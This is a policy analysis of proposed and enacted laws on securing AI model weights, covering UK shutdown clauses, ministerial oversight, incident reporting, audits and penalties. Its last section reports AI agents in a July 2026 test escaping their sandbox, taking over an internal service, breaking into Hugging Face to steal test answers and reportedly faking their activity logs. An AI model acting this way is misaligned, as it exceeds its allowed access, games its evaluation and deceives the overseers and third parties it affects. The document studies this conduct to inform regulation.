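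Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding then tabled a version in the Lords, which UK Parliament published in its August list of amendments. Regulations could let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

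- someone or something has compromised one or more of the systems that the Bill protects;
- an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise carries a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This test is stricter than the government's own test for vendor directions. Under "reasonable grounds to believe", a court can ask what evidence the minister had, while the vendor test's wording, "the Secretary of State considers", mostly limits the court to asking whether the minister's view was rational.

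The clause would also require data centres used for AI to have equipment that lets them obey a shutdown order and secure channels for receiving one, and to hold regular exercises. These requirements are worth copying even in a law with narrower powers, because an order to isolate a cluster is useless if nobody on duty knows how to do it.

Before resuming, an operator or AI provider would have to follow a "post-mortem" process that includes reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another. OpenAI's premature restart of its cyber tests in July shows why this is the right condition. But the clause does not name anyone to decide when an operator has done enough, and it sets no limit on how long a shutdown can last. Regulations could address both points, though limits this important belong in the Act.

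The clause has other drafting problems. It makes breaking the rules on preparation and resumption an offence, but doesn't expressly do the same for disobeying a shutdown order. The right to go to the High Court is also unclear, and some of its cross-references point to the wrong subsections. The right appears to apply when ministers enforce those rules, for example by closing premises, but the clause might not give a company a specific right to contest the original shutdown order.

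The clause would also do little about stolen weights. If a human spy copied a model, no AI system would have contributed to the compromise, so the minister couldn't act. If the spy later used the stolen model to attack British hospitals, the attack might meet the test, but the model could be running on a server in another country. Shutting down the developer's data centre would then punish the developer without stopping the stolen copy.

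Even during a theft of model weights, shutting down a data centre is a crude response, because blocking outgoing data protects the weights and lets the rest of the building operate. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that an outage at a data centre serving large cloud companies or financial institutions has consequences far beyond the site. A minister who ordered a shutdown could stop a bank's payments to protect weights that the developer could have isolated in minutes.

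The government rejected the clause, but it doesn't seem to object to every restriction. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covers a separate complaint, that British firms also need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology.

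### Ministers, experts and judges

Clement-Jones separately proposed giving the AI Security Institute power to inspect certain frontier systems and require remedial action, including suspending a system that fails the Institute's safety standards. The Institute's technical staff would judge a technical danger better than a minister, and they have less to gain politically. But voters can't remove them, and some orders require weighing a security risk against harm to the public, such as when an order would cut off a service that hospitals use. The Institute could advise on what is dangerous and what would work, and a minister could take responsibility for the order.

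A law can also require a court's approval before the government uses the power. An emergency switch has supporters in the US, where an AI Kill Switch Act has been proposed, but Anthropic's draft bill would require a federal court order. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this question, since the US government took action against its models in June 2026, but that doesn't make the safeguard a bad one. A judge who must approve an order first can refuse one that has no evidence behind it. If a court only reviews the order a month later, the developer may already have lost its customers.

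Prior approval takes time, and a thief may need only a few hours. Britain's surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, has a workable compromise. A minister issues the most intrusive warrants, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve them. In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant first, but the commissioner must decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day after it is issued. Under the same arrangement, a minister could issue an order to protect model weights on a Friday night and would have to justify it by Wednesday.

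Judges may still defer too much to ministers on national security, and they would usually hear only the government's side at first. The law should therefore let a security-cleared advocate argue against the order on the developer's behalf when the evidence is secret.

### What Parliament controls

Ministers have only the powers that an Act gives them. A court can strike down a regulation or direction that exceeds those powers, but it can't strike down the Act itself. Parliament's control over how ministers use a power depends on the procedure it writes into the Act.

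Both Houses would have to approve regulations that decide who can receive directions under the government's amendments. Regulations on the timetable for vendor decisions would take effect unless either House voted to annul them, which is a weaker check because someone has to organise the opposition. Under either procedure, Parliament normally can't amend regulations and has to accept or reject them as a whole.

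In urgent cases ministers could make the first kind of regulations without a vote. The regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them, not counting any period when either House is adjourned for more than four days. If a minister made them on the first day of a six-week summer recess, they could last 70 days without a vote. A lapse wouldn't undo anything ministers had already done under the regulations, and ministers could make new ones in their place. The safeguard would be stronger if the law required Parliament to be recalled, or barred a minister from renewing lapsed regulations on the same facts.

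These votes also cover only the list of organisations. Once a company is on it, a minister can direct it without asking Parliament. That is unavoidable in an emergency, since Parliament can't debate a secret order within hours. The limits in the Act therefore have to be the main check on the minister, because nobody will vote on the individual case.

Two Lords committees found problems with the Bill. One of them, the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, examines the powers that bills give to ministers. In response to its seventh report, Clement-Jones proposed removing two "Henry VIII powers", which would let ministers amend the Act by regulation. One would let a minister change the consultation and parliamentary procedure required for a code of practice, and the other what the government must cover in its reports on how the legislation is working.

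Both would let the government change the checks on itself. There are good reasons to let ministers update a technical threshold by regulation, such as the amount of training compute that brings a developer within the law, but much less reason to let them reduce the scrutiny of their own decisions. An AI security law should leave any such reduction to Parliament.

The Constitution Committee recommended a proper right of appeal. Clement-Jones's amendment would give a company 28 days to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a senior specialist court, against a penalty or an official finding that it had broken a direction. The tribunal would decide whether the finding was right, and no penalty would take effect until it had decided. Without the amendment, a company would have to rely on judicial review, in which a court mainly checks whether the decision was lawful, rational and fair. The amendment does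 not allow appeals against the direction itself, so a company that thought a direction was mistaken would apparently have to disobey it before it could get a full hearing on the merits.

Clement-Jones also proposed an open consultation of at least eight weeks before ministers make certain regulations, issue codes or give directions to a whole class of companies. Ministers could shorten this period in urgent cases if they published their reasons, and national security directions to a specific company would be exempt. This division is sensible because eight weeks is a reasonable time to discuss how every developer should store its weights, but would be too long if one developer were about to lose them.

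### The risk of political misuse

A government that can stop a company from offering its main product can also use that power as a threat. A minister might want a developer to accept a defence contract, drop a lawsuit or change what its chatbot tells voters. The developer would have to take even a hint seriously, and if it complied, the threat would never come before a court. Referral schemes offer a less obvious way to apply pressure. The proposed UK scheme could select purchases by vendor, so the government could burden a developer it disliked by requiring its customers to seek clearance for each contract.

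Two commentators on the Bill have raised similar worries. Smith objects that the October clause on AI would give ministers very broad discretion, and that the government introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving only one real opportunity for scrutiny. Mondaq counts 64 government amendments to the Bill and says more power is going to the executive than to those who scrutinise it. Neither shows that ministers intend to misuse their powers, but a law outlasts the ministers who pass it, so drafters should assume that a less scrupulous government will one day use it.

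The government's amendments offer some protection by requiring ministers to publish a notice of each vendor direction, naming the recipient and summarising the reasons. Ministers would also have to report every year how many directions they had given, varied and revoked. They could leave out anything that would harm national security or do unreasonable commercial damage, so the public would learn how many secret directions there were but not whether they were justified. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, should receive the full text of every secret direction given to an AI developer.

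The Conservative peers Viscount Camrose and Lord Markham, with Lord Holmes, proposed a register of foreign powers that threaten critical British systems. It would have to include states that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had confirmed as attackers within the past seven years. This would make it harder to invent a foreign threat for political reasons. But the register would only inform ministers' decisions, and many dangers to model weights come from criminals, employees or the models themselves.

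The better protection is to limit what an order can require. The table illustrates how a law on model weights could do this. Orders that do more damage require stronger evidence and expire sooner.

| Order | What the minister must show | Approval | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a threat | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk to protected weights | Minister | One request |
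| Block outgoing data, or move or lock down weights | Reasonable grounds to believe a compromise is happening or imminent, and that the developer can't or won't act in time or the government can't share what it knows | Minister, then a judge within three working days | 14 days |
| Stop training or running a named model | The same, and that locking down the weights would not be enough | A judge first, or within 24 hours if urgent | 7 days |
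| Shut down a data centre | The same, and that no order limited to one developer's systems would work | A judge first, or within 24 hours if urgent | 48 hours |

A judge could renew any of the last three orders on fresh evidence. The developer could appeal on the merits from the first day, but would have to obey in the meantime unless the court suspended the order. The court could award compensation if it later found that the government had no reasonable basis for an order. Compensation, which the Lords shutdown clause already included, gives ministers a reason to prefer the least damaging order.

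The Act should also forbid ministers from using directions to control a model's outputs, influence a commercial negotiation or obtain a copy of the weights. Without the last prohibition, a government that could order a developer to move its weights could have them sent to a government server.

These limits would sometimes slow the government down or leave it unable to act. None of the four orders would cover dangers unrelated to protected weights, such as an AI agent's attack on a power company. Parliament may want to debate and create a separate power for such dangers, but that power shouldn't come from a loose reading of a law against theft.

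Ministers can also end up using directions in place of proper rules. If they order three developers in a year to encrypt the same kind of backup, they should consult on a rule that applies to all developers. The Act could require the regulator to review each direction within six months of its expiry and, as far as secrecy allows, publish its view on whether the measure belongs in the regulations.

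## Reporting, inspection and penalties

The law has to require developers to report security incidents, because they usually find out first. If a regulator and a minister don't know about a theft, the regulator can't check how the developer handled it and the minister can't order the developer to move its weights. Telecoms law already requires providers to report. Ofcom's *General statement of policy under section 105Y of the Communications Act 2003* explains when the regulator expects providers to report and how it checks compliance.

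Two bills in Congress would impose federal reporting duties on AI developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was still with a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a shorter bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that Moran thought a standalone bill could attract support from both parties and move faster. In August, PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed the bill as introduced.

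### What developers must report, and when

The table compares the rules as of December 2026. It includes the telecoms law, which covers networks rather than model weights, as an example that AI law could follow.

| Law | Status | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | First deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK telecoms | In force | Significant effect on a network, or access that would let someone cause one | No | As soon as reasonably practicable; Ofcom expects 3 hours if urgent, otherwise usually 72 | Ofcom | 10% of relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day for a continuing breach |
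| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (as introduced) | Not yet law | Significant impact on a covered service, actual or likely | No | 24 hours, full notice in 72 | The sector's regulator, with a copy to the national cyber response team | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU NIS2 Directive | In force through national laws | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | No | 24 hours, full notice in 72 | National response team or regulator | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for "essential" companies |
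| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Act: a serious incident. Code: also a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration | Act: yes. Code: no | Act: without undue delay. Code: 5 days for such a breach | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force | Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Yes, death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
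| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | Yes | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, framework duty from 2028 | As in California | Yes | Check enrolled Act | Check enrolled Act | Check enrolled Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Any unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration | No | 72 hours, or 24 to the police if life is in imminent danger | Under Secretary of Commerce | $1 million per violation per day |
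| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Unauthorised access, theft, a credible attempt, some near misses | No | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per violation per day |

The state laws require developers to report a theft only after the stolen model hurts someone, by which time they have little chance of tracing the copy. The FRONTIER Act drops this harm test. Its sponsors also shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in their June draft to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*.

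The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Only the Code lists the exfiltration of weights as something to report within five days. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a theft of weights until the stolen model causes harm of this kind.

NIS2 and the UK Bill concern services, but the EU's detailed rules for cloud companies also treat an incident as significant if it could expose the company's own trade secrets. Secret weights would normally qualify as trade secrets, so a developer that also sells cloud computing, as Google does, might have to report a theft from the systems those rules cover. A cloud company that lost another developer's weights would have to report under a different criterion.

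The best reporting trigger to copy is in telecoms law, which requires a provider to report unauthorised access that puts someone in a position to cause a further, significant compromise. Ofcom applies this duty "however briefly" the access lasted, and even if other defences would probably have stopped the attacker. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to report an intruder who obtained a login that could unlock the model weights, even if the intruder had not copied anything.

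The seven-day reporting deadline in Moran's bill is too long for a theft in progress. In the earlier example, a thief who compressed the weights and used five connections needed only five days to remove them. The bill does require the Secretary to set a faster deadline for ongoing serious risks, but it doesn't specify how fast. Ofcom's three-hour notice is more useful because the provider has to report only that it knows of the problem and roughly what the problem is. A law on model weights could require the same notice within three hours, a full report within 72 hours and a final one within a month.

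A developer might have to file several of these reports on the same night. France's bill to implement NIS2 would partly solve this. ChannelNews's *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that the version the National Assembly passed on 17 November would create a single portal for reports to four authorities.

### Near misses

An attack that fails can reveal the same weakness as one that succeeds. Miller argues that near misses provide the early warning with AI agents, and criticises the UK Bill for making it voluntary for companies to report them. According to HSF Kramer, the government said on 12 October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses.

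It is difficult to decide which events companies should have to report. Baroness Harding proposed an amendment, published by UK Parliament, that would require covered companies to report every near miss and every "cyber threat" within 72 hours. The amendment defines a threat as any potential event that could harm a company's systems or users. A large company faces hundreds of these a day, and a regulator that received them all would miss the few that matter. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to narrow the Bill to cover only events "likely to have" an adverse effect, instead of those "capable of having" one.

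Moran's bill covers attempted weight thefts that had a credible prospect of success, and serious incidents that only luck prevented, for example because a user had no bad intentions. For weights, a rule could require a report whenever an attacker or a model got past all but one of the safeguards. This test would add little work if the law also requires layers of protection, because developers would already have to know how many independent safeguards they have.

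### How Ofcom checks compliance

Incident reports cover only the failures that a company has noticed and admits. Ofcom therefore also collects evidence from providers that have reported nothing, mainly through written demands for information. It planned to spend about six months on a first demand to each large provider, then make at least four more about nine months apart. At that pace, covering the whole code of practice would take about three and a half years, and a frontier developer would have replaced most of its systems by then.

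Ofcom can also carry out a formal assessment or commission someone else to do it. The provider must cooperate and pay Ofcom's reasonable costs. An assessment notice can require the provider to run particular tests, let outsiders run tests, make staff who are willing available for interview, and admit inspectors to business premises to examine documents and equipment. The provider normally needn't comply with the notice until its time to appeal has run out. Ofcom can demand urgent action, but the provider can ask a court to set aside the urgency requirement.

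Testing is the part of the telecoms regime most worth copying for model weights. Ofcom may require a test that risks causing damage, but only if the test uses techniques a real attacker might use. Ofcom also runs a voluntary scheme called TBEST, in which an independent company attacks a provider in up to four ways: from the internet, as an insider, through a supplier and, where relevant, against physical infrastructure. The testers stop when they reach agreed "flags", which show that they could have reached a critical system. For example, they may take over the software that controls administrators' access without touching the network core behind it.

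The same method would let testers prove that they could steal weights, but they would never obtain a copy. A developer could plant a dummy file of the same size behind the same defences, and the testers could try to remove it within the 100 days suggested earlier. A regulator would learn more from the result than from a written description of the controls. After a TBEST exercise, the provider writes a plan to fix what the testers found, and Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, monitor the work.

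If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that a provider has broken a security duty and that a compromise has happened or is imminent, it can order interim steps before finishing its investigation. It must first tell the provider what it proposes and consider the reply, then start or finish enforcement as soon as reasonably practicable. This power would suit a case where a developer wanted to restart training without closing the route an intruder had used. It is too slow for a theft in progress, which needs the minister's emergency order.

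### Auditors and licensed verifiers

American legislators rely more on private inspectors. In Illinois, auditors check each year whether a developer has kept its own security promises, so they can catch one that promised multifactor login and never installed it, but not one that promised very little.

The FRONTIER Act requires a similar annual audit of large developers. The developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the bill doesn't require experience of network security or espionage, which matters more for protecting model weights.

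Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, and send the report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer couldn't soften it first. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, and disobeying would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

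Safeguards count as "adequate" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier could approve a very useful model with badly protected weights. The verifier should also have to decide whether the developer can withstand the class of attacker that the government has told the developer to plan for.

Inspectors paid by the companies they inspect have a reason to be lenient, because a strict inspector may lose the next contract. The bill counters this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This gives it a strong reason to report problems, but also to recommend every fix it can think of. A simpler remedy is for the regulator to choose the inspector and charge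 the developer for the inspection.

Some in the industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing rules in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Their concern about data has some basis, because a verifier with several clients would hold descriptions of how the world's most valuable models are protected, and would be a better target than any one client. The security duty should apply to such a firm even if it never holds model weights.

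### Who can do the inspecting

Inspectors of a frontier developer need to understand AI training systems and attacks by foreign intelligence services, and some need clearance to read classified reports on those attacks. Few people have both kinds of knowledge and a clearance. The FRONTIER Act's list of licensing requirements for verifiers covers their methods, technical qualifications and independence, but not security clearance.

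The government office overseeing the verifiers would also need experts. The text of the bill supports the criticism in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The post of Under Secretary appears in a definition, and its holder would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. Fees from large developers would cover only the cost of the public register, so reading incident reports would depend on money from Congress.

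In Britain, the NCSC has expertise in attackers, the AI Security Institute in AI models, and Ofcom and the Information Commission in regulation. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government has resisted, according to Mondaq. Another of Baroness Harding's amendments would have let the Institute as well as the Commission demand a progress report from a digital company after an incident.

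The duties would cover perhaps a dozen developers, so one team of cleared specialists from the NCSC and the Institute could inspect them all. Protecting weights doesn't require a single regulator for the whole economy, but one named regulator should take the legal decisions so that developers know whose instructions to follow and whose to appeal. Developers should cover the cost, as telecoms providers do, because it is small compared with a training budget and taxpayers have no reason to subsidise it.

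### Keeping reports from helping attackers

A thief could use a full incident report to attack other developers, and each additional office that receives the report is another place to steal it from. Under the FRONTIER Act, any state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports. Moran's bill would require reports to describe the attack route and the failed safeguard, as far as the developer knows them. It would also require the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if serious harm was imminent or continuing.

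California requires much less. Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A weights law could use a similarly short form for the first notice. Inspectors could then read the technical details at the developer's premises, where the files would stay. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers restrict auditors in this way, including by limiting note-taking and copying. It permits restrictions on verifiers only if they are tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Because verifiers are the inspectors who see the most, the bill should also permit restrictions that protect security.

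One clause of the bill gives the government a redacted copy of the annual audit report, but another requires developers to send the government an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. A developer could exploit this conflict to hide its weakest points from the regulator. The regulator should always be able to read the full text, even if it can't take a copy away.

Section 393 of the UK's *Communications Act 2003* forbids Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, to disclose information about a business without that business's consent, with exceptions such as criminal investigations and the work of other public bodies. Sharing with foreign governments needs separate limits. Telecompaper reports that the UK government plans to restrict such sharing under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that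 includes the US.

The public still needs some account of how the law is working. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly, anonymised totals from 2028. Because there are so few developers, even a total can identify a company. The regulator should therefore withhold details until the developer has fixed the weakness and other developers have checked for it.

### What a $20 billion developer would pay

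Giant, the invented developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, promises in its published framework to fix serious flaws within 14 days, but leaves one unfixed for 60. A thief uses the flaw to copy its best model. Giant tells the authorities 33 days after it learns of the theft. The thief hasn't yet hurt anyone. The table shows the maximum penalty under each law, assuming that the law covers Giant and that each late day counts as a separate violation where the text allows this.

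| Rule | Calculation | Maximum | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms ceiling, applied to AI | 10% of all turnover | $2 billion | 10% |
| UK Bill, as introduced | 4% | $800 million | 4% |
| EU AI Act | 3% | $600 million | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act | 46 days late with the fix and 30 with the report, at $1 million a day | $76 million | 0.38% |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 26 days late with the report, at $2 million a day | $52 million | 0.26% |
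| California or New York, first violation | One broken promise; no report due without an injury | $1 million | 0.005% |

Giant earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. A state penalty might embarrass it, but wouldn't affect a decision about its security budget.

In the earlier example, a developer gained only $20 million from a $50 million security measure, so the expected penalty for skipping it must be at least $30 million to make the measure worthwhile. If a developer that skips the measure has a 10% chance of receiving the maximum fine, the expected penalty is $200 million under the telecoms ceiling, $60 million under the EU's, $4.6 million under the FRONTIER Act (counting only the late fix) and $100,000 in California. Only the telecoms and EU ceilings, which are set as percentages, would change the developer's decision, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

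Telecoms fines are based on "relevant" turnover, meaning turnover from the regulated business. If an AI law counted only UK sales, and Giant's were $1 billion, the maximum fine would fall from $2 billion to $100 million. The law should therefore base the maximum on worldwide turnover.

A ceiling based on a percentage of turnover alone also fails for Stealth, the company with a huge model and no revenue, because its maximum fine would be zero. The EU's minimum ceiling of €15 million helps a little, but Stealth spends $2 billion a year. A ceiling of 10% of turnover or of annual spending, whichever is higher, would expose it to a fine of up to $200 million.

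Daily penalties are better suited to late reports, since the amount owed grows with each day of delay. They need to be large enough for the company to notice. Ofcom's penalty of £100,000 a day would be trivial for a company that earns about $55 million a day.

### Private claims

Fines go to the state, so they don't compensate people harmed by the theft of a model. Section 105W of the *Communications Act 2003* also lets people sue UK telecoms providers for losses caused by a breach of their main security duties, which providers owe to anyone the breach may affect. A provider has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. Claimants need Ofcom's consent to sue, which discourages weak claims but leaves victims dependent on a regulator that may prefer to avoid publicity.

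A hospital attacked with a stolen model would struggle to win a claim against the developer. It would have to prove that the attackers used that model, that they obtained it through the developer's breach, and that they couldn't have done the same damage with a freely available one. The developer and the intelligence agencies would hold most of the evidence. Private claims are therefore unlikely to be the main way to enforce a duty to protect weights. They are still worth including, because the harm could be far larger than any fine, and some cases will be clear. The American laws offer victims less. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's act, and the FRONTIER Act gives that role to federal and state attorneys general.

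### Personal liability for executives

When a company is fined, its shareholders pay, and the executive who refused to fund a security project may already have left. In the summer of 2026 Baroness Morgan, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Ludford proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let regulators fine senior executives personally. SC Media UK reported the peers' debate on the idea in *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*.

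The clause would apply if a company broke its duties with an executive's consent or connivance, or through an executive's neglect. The regulator would have to explain the allegation and consider the executive's reply before imposing a proportionate penalty. The clause sets no separate maximum for individuals. It also covers a "manager", so a company might try to blame a head of security who had asked for money and not received it.

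Personal liability makes most sense for the people who control the budget. A law on securing model weights could require each developer to name a board member who approves its security plan, and make that person liable for ignoring a written warning or hiding a breach. It shouldn't punish anyone merely because a theft succeeded. This distinction already exists in British company reporting. According to HSF Kramer, the Financial Reporting Council has confirmed that a board's yearly declaration about its controls is not a guarantee of cyber security.

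### Whether heavy penalties discourage candour

The main objection to these rules is that a company facing a large fine will hide its mistakes. Suppose Giant discovers that its own neglect allowed a theft, and expects a $100 million fine if it reports this. It thinks there is a 30% chance that someone else will expose the theft. If concealment carries no extra penalty, staying silent has an expected cost of $30 million, so Giant has a financial incentive not to report.

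A legislator can change that calculation by raising the fine for concealing a theft or lowering the fine for reporting one promptly. Concealment would cost more than reporting if the total fine for a concealed theft exceeded about $333 million. A discount that cut the fine for a prompt report to $25 million would also make reporting cheaper. California's $1 million is far too small for the first method, but the EU's ceiling is high enough. A developer that can count on a discount has less reason to prevent the theft, so the discount should shrink for repeated failures and disappear for reckless ones.

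Moran's bill offers the strongest protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, in court or before a regulator, and governments couldn't use its contents to regulate or take enforcement action against that developer. The report would also be exempt from public disclosure, and submitting it wouldn't waive legal privilege. The government could still use it to address risks to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting duty. The developer would remain liable for the underlying failure if independent evidence proved it.

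This protection is too broad for a law with a security duty. A regulator that learned of an unguarded server from a report could act against the immediate danger, but might have to prove the breach without the document that revealed it. A hospital suing for damages would have the same difficulty. Baroness Harding's narrower near-miss amendment provides that a notification alone creates no new liability, but doesn't stop the regulator from using what it learns.

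US aviation separates reporting from enforcement. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary AI incident hub based partly on this scheme. Such a scheme would work less well as the only channel for reporting incidents involving model weights, because a report from one of a dozen developers is harder to keep anonymous than a report from one of many thousands of pilots. But it would suit near misses, which developers could report to the NCSC or the AI Security Institute under a promise that the reports wouldn't be passed to the enforcement team. Developers should still report an actual compromise to the regulator, which should reduce the penalty for prompt reporting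 but not grant immunity.

No one knows how much penalties deter reporting in practice. Ofcom's count of cyberattacks is suspiciously low, but providers might have hidden some attacks or only failed to notice them.

Protecting whistleblowers makes concealment riskier for developers, even if fines stay the same. California protects certain staff of frontier developers who report serious dangers, and the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. If such measures raised the chance of exposure from 30% to 60%, the fine needed to make concealment unprofitable on average would fall from $333 million to $167 million.

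## Testing a draft law against two incidents

A drafter can find the gaps in a law by applying it to an event day by day. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test rather than model weights, so the incident shows what a law about weights would not cover. The second incident, a theft, is fictional.

### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

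| Date | What happened | What the people responding did not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | What this meant for containment |
| 27 June | An alarm led OpenAI staff to a cyber test, which they let continue | That agents had taken control of an internal service the day before |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found the takeover, repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests | That agents had been coordinating their work |
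| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them | Who was responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and said it had told law enforcement | Which model had done it, and whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected its own data | That its own agents were the attackers |
| 19–21 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to its agents. It found the link on 20 July, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role the next day | How many other services the agents had used |
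| 28 July | OpenAI reported that the agents had also used four accounts on other services | Why the models had behaved this way |
| 26 August | OpenAI and independent investigators published reports | Whether OpenAI should have acted sooner |

OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognize the significance of what the team saw in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. If a deadline starts when "the developer" learns of an incident, OpenAI could argue that it learned in July, although some of its employees had seen part of the problem in May. The Act should start the deadline when any employee whose work includes security or testing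 learns of the incident. Otherwise, a company could delay its deadlines by keeping its teams from sharing information.

OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face because it had kept evidence. On 20 July its staff searched files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and found Hugging Face logins. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these logins during its own response. If OpenAI had deleted the files to clean up quickly, it might have taken longer to learn what its agents had done.

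The early public accounts were incomplete. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) originally called the more capable of its models "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for the public. If a law requires a full report within 72 hours, developers are likely to make such mistakes. The law should require them to correct their reports promptly, and penalise only those who mislead the regulator knowingly or carelessly.

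### Whether state law required disclosure

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, ask whether OpenAI had to disclose any of this. They examine California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury, and the break-in caused none of the required kind. The remaining category has three conditions:

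- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour;
- the incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena considered deception arguable. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may have used every means available without hiding it. According to Mission Local, the investigators reported in August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception.

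Arnold and Llerena think the condition about evaluations is also arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, since the exclusion depends on the behaviour the test was designed to elicit. The risk condition is the hardest to meet. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential harm somewhat. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

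California's officials agreed that the incident wasn't reportable. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. California's position mattered most because New York's act had not yet taken effect and Illinois had only just enacted its own.

A duty to report under SB 53 would have added little in this case. The 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. The duty matters more for incidents that companies do not disclose. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegation, and the figure does not mean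 that 80 attacks succeeded.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, would require developers to report certain incidents and preserve the records, according to CFO Dive. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have applied to the break-in. The bill's text was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which may explain the gap. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering the incident, because it would make a loss of control over a model reportable even if nobody suffered harm.

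Excluding testing is a mistake because developers often run their most capable models in tests with the fewest safeguards. A law can instead exempt the behaviour that a test is meant to produce, as long as that behaviour stays within the test environment. Fortune (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* report that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

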